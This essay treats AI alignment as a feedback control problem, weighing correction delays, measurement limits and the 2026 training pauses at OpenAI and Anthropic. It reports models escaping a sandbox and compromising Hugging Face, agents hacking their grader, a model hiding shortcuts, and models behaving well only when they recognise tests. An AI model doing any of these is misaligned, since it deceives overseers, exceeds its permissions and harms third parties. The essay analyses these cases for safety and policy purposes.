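All of the safety training in the previous section takes place at one stage of a model's development. Developers are now moving towards continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. A model that starts out safe may not stay safe through these changes. Some researchers therefore argue that alignment, or getting an AI system to do what people want, is a feedback control problem.

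### Steering instead of aiming

A rocket bound for Mars illustrates the case for feedback control. If it were only aimed well at launch, turbulence and small variations in thrust would make it miss by millions of kilometres. It arrives because it measures its errors and corrects them on the way. Much of the older theory of AI risk assumed that developers would have to give an AI exactly the right values before it began to improve itself. Supporters of feedback control agree that trying to do this would be hopeless, but they deny that it is necessary.

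Suppose that each round of self-improvement doubles any deviation from the intended behaviour. A deviation of 0.1 then exceeds 100 after ten rounds, and making the initial deviation a thousand times smaller delays this by only ten rounds. If the developers remove three-quarters of the deviation after each round, it halves each round and falls to about 0.0001 after ten. If they remove less than half, it keeps growing.

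Good initial training still helps, because a model that starts close to the intended behaviour should respond more predictably to corrections and be less likely to resist them. Developers then need tests that detect every important kind of deviation, ways to correct it (such as further fine-tuning), and enough time between rounds to test and correct the model. A rough understanding of how it responds to corrections may be enough, as it is when designing a thermostat, provided each correction moves the model's behaviour in the right direction.

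Today's training is partly aiming and partly steering. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) treats a network's weights as a control input and training as an open-loop design problem, in which the designer works out the whole input in advance. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes training on human feedback as a closed loop, though that loop ends when training does.

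Elija Perrier makes a more formal proposal in *Out of Control*. Perrier thinks that alignment research mostly reports observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise, and that it lacks a shared account of how safeguards at different levels affect one another. Perrier proposes a stack of ten layers, from computer hardware to regulation, each with its own state, measurements and means of control. A guarantee proved for one layer could then serve as an assumption in the design of the next.

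Perrier illustrates this with a toy model of training:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here w is the list of weights, u is the update, y is a single safety score and c describes how each weight affects the score. The updates come from an LQG controller, the type Doyle showed to have no guaranteed stability margins. It estimates the weights from the score and uses those estimates to choose each update. *Out of Control* presents this combination of estimation and control as provably optimal, even though the controller observes only y.

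The example does not work with more than one weight. Suppose the score is the sum of two weights. If noise raises one weight by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the score stays the same, so the filter cannot detect the change. If the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01 per step, the undetected error typically reaches about 1 after 10,000 steps, and it keeps growing. The example requires a steady filter, which exists only if the noise never affects more than one combination of weights. Perrier offers the model only as an illustration. More measurements would reduce the problem, but a language model has billions of weights.

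### How long a correction may take

Feedback also has to arrive in time. Let m be a deviation that grows by itself at a rate p, and suppose that developers correct it with strength k, based on a measurement that is out of date by τ:

dm/dt = p·m(t) − k·m(t−τ)

If p·τ is 1 or more, this loop is unstable for every k, because any correction strong enough to overcome the growth overshoots. The deviation doubles every 0.69/p, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.4 doubling times. If a deviation doubles every four weeks, the developers have less than six weeks to detect, understand and correct it. A controller that predicts the deviation can tolerate a longer delay, but only if its predictions are accurate.

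Developers must also change the model more slowly than they can check it. If a full set of tests takes four weeks and the model changes every week, the results always apply to a model four versions old. Adaptive controllers need the same separation of time scales, and the windsurfing approach achieves it by checking the response after every small step.

In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI now helps with the research. If tests take as long as before, the models now change twice as much while the tests run. If deviations also grow twice as fast, the permitted delay in the example falls from just under six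 weeks to just under three. However, METR measured progress on tasks, and nobody has measured p for misalignment.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down first. In the summer, models with reduced safeguards broke out of their isolated environment while the company was testing their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A second concern, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its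 AI Training*.

A second pause followed when a research model gained limited internet access. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. The 35 seconds begin with the decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, but τ in the equation above also includes the time monitors and people take to notice a problem and reach that decision. If the stopping system fails, output halts, so the failure should not leave a model running unsupervised. Stopping a training job is usually a safe backup, unlike stopping a moving car, but it cannot undo what a model has already done to another company's computers.

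During the September pause, OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is a little like gain. An agent that reacts strongly to an unfinished task gets more done, but it also tries harder to get past obstacles it should respect.

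On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks, that no incident prompted it, and that more than 100 technical employees were moving from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This condition makes the delay a form of feedback because, unlike a fixed pause, its length can depend on what the developers find.

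Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency lengthen it. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

### What the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

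Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. The first two columns of estimates in the table are Lifland's. The last is from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
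|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

The estimates agree fairly well, but Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their work does not independently confirm it. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

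Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A simplified version of the loop shows how this works. Suppose that capability grows at a rate proportional to the capability of the model the researchers are using, and that it would double every 60 days without a wait. With a wait of τ, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a·e^(−g·τ)

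where a is the growth rate without a wait. A 14-day wait lengthens the doubling time from 60 to 69 days, and a 60-day wait lengthens it to 94. The growth continues, but over four doublings the two waits add 36 and 134 days. Delay is harmful in the loop that corrects a model and useful in the loop that accelerates research.

In September Amodei had argued for slowing down enough to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock estimate that the longer wait would provide about a third of a year, and Anthropic's own wait about a tenth of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that it takes only six more generations of models to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a critical level of capability, in which case waiting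 14 days each time would add up to 84 days.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) raises another doubt, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. There is no evidence for this, but a public announcement cannot rule it out. Outside evaluators with access to the company's plans could check, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

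These forecasts measure only how far capabilities are postponed. Six weeks of work by 100 people on alignment and security could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Lifland also sees some value in practising a wait before a longer one becomes necessary. But if safety work needs years, as Lifland believes, six weeks is far too short.

### Which control assumptions hold

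An engineer who certifies a flight controller has a model of the aircraft and an estimate of the model's error. AI developers have nothing comparable for the behaviour of a system they have not yet trained. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledges that these safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

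Perrier answers this kind of objection by pointing out that robust and stochastic control exist for systems that nobody can model exactly. But robust control needs a bound on the model's error, and stochastic control needs probabilities for the noise. Even the more modest requirement that corrections push in the right direction can fail. When Google accidentally penalised a model for admitting to shortcuts, the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

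Measurement is a bigger problem because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, may change its behaviour when it is being measured. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. A model could also behave well only when it recognised a test. If it recognised 80 per cent of tests and broke no rules in those, the measured rate of violations would be a fifth of the real one. A controller that brought the measured rate down to 1 per cent would then leave the real rate at 5 per cent. If more capable models recognised more tests, the error would grow as the consequences became more serious.

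Perrier suggests treating such cases as a game and designing for the worst the opponent can do. The designer must then list what the opponent can do, which becomes harder as the model becomes more capable. Supporters of feedback control point out that developers can inspect every weight and internal signal, which no psychologist can do with a person. They concede that interpretability, the study of what those signals mean, must advance significantly before this access provides full measurements.

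Outside measurement has limits too. METR had access to internal data for its November estimate, but in the published version Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. So readers have to rely partly on METR's judgement.

AI developers have stronger means of correction than engineers have in much of control engineering. They can retrain a model, restrict what it can access or return to an earlier version. They can also pause training while they investigate, whereas a pilot cannot stop an unstable aircraft in mid-air. In the equation for m, a pause sets p to zero, so the deviation does not grow during the investigation, however long it takes.

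A developer can correct or switch off only the copies of a model that it controls. If someone steals the weights, the developer can do neither to the stolen copy, so in control terms, securing the weights protects the developer's ability to act. Anthropic gave the security of its weights as one of the two main reasons for delaying pretraining.

Many safety guarantees in control theory also require a known limit on disturbances. Gradual drift during fine-tuning may have one, but attackers look for inputs outside any limit that developers have tested. The same fault can also do more harm in a more capable model, so the acceptable error shrinks as capability rises. Amodei, the head of a rival company, worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents no more misaligned than those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause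 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### No proven waterbed for trained models

Nobody appears to have proved a counterpart of Bode's integral, the theorem behind the waterbed effect, for trained AI models. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues present control-theoretic results about other properties. One treats a network's ability to approximate any continuous function as a question of controllability, meaning whether some choice of inputs can steer a system where the designer wants. Another shows that transformers behave like a consensus algorithm, in which separate quantities move towards a common value.

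These results describe how signals pass through the layers of a network. A Bode-type theorem about alignment would have to cover the slower loop in which developers test and change the model, and show that reducing one kind of failure necessarily increases another. Refusals don't follow such a law, because a model that gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can refuse more of the harmful ones and fewer of the harmless ones. The claim that making a model safer in one respect must make it worse elsewhere therefore rests on an analogy with Bode's theorem.

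The result about delay needs fewer assumptions. It holds wherever a deviation grows faster the larger it is and the correction is proportional to an old measurement. Whether misalignment grows this way is an open question. If each round of training instead added a fixed amount of error, a slow correction would leave a larger error but could still keep it bounded.

### When rivals set the pace

Unlike pilots, AI developers are under pressure to speed up when others do. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a company's three-month lead.

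Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley explains why a worried company might continue anyway. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly itself, but only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. If stopping would let the rival take the lead, then by the company's own estimate, stopping would lower the chance by 20 points. But the rival may believe the same about itself. Both would then continue at full speed, even if both thought it would be better for everyone to slow down.

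Perrier's framework models this kind of problem as a dynamic game, though for interacting AI systems. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the way to change the outcome is to change the players' incentives or available actions. OpenAI's policy paper likewise calls for collective action by frontier companies, combined with government measures that shift incentives. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), which notes that agreement could be difficult. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support.

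But governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Governments would respond faster if an agency could lengthen a waiting period without a new law, but someone would still have to measure when a longer wait was necessary.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how far coordination must go. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far more than the American lead over China allows. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement. It would resume research only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China but, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

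### The case for speed

Part of Amodei's reason is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Another part is that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. When a cure is delayed, people die who could have been saved, even if nobody can name them.

As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, so a one-year delay would lead to 10 million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost as long as it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points. For a catastrophe that would kill 100 million, it would have to lower the chance by more than 10 points. The case for slowing down therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcomes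 could be and on whether developers would use the time well.

Moving too slowly can also hold back safety research. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models could not yet act coherently in the world. In his view, studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Engineers face a similar problem when a plant's signals vary too little to reveal its properties. But Amodei regards today's models as an almost endless source of insight, so this argument now favours slowing down.

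He also thinks a leading company can raise standards at other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He concedes that staying ahead also accelerates the whole field. His evidence comes from his own company, and it does not show whether the higher standards outweigh the acceleration.

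The forecasts of small delays weaken the objection that Anthropic's decision postpones cures. If a six-week pause in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it probably does not postpone cures by much more. Holding back a finished model is different, because users lose what it could already do for them.
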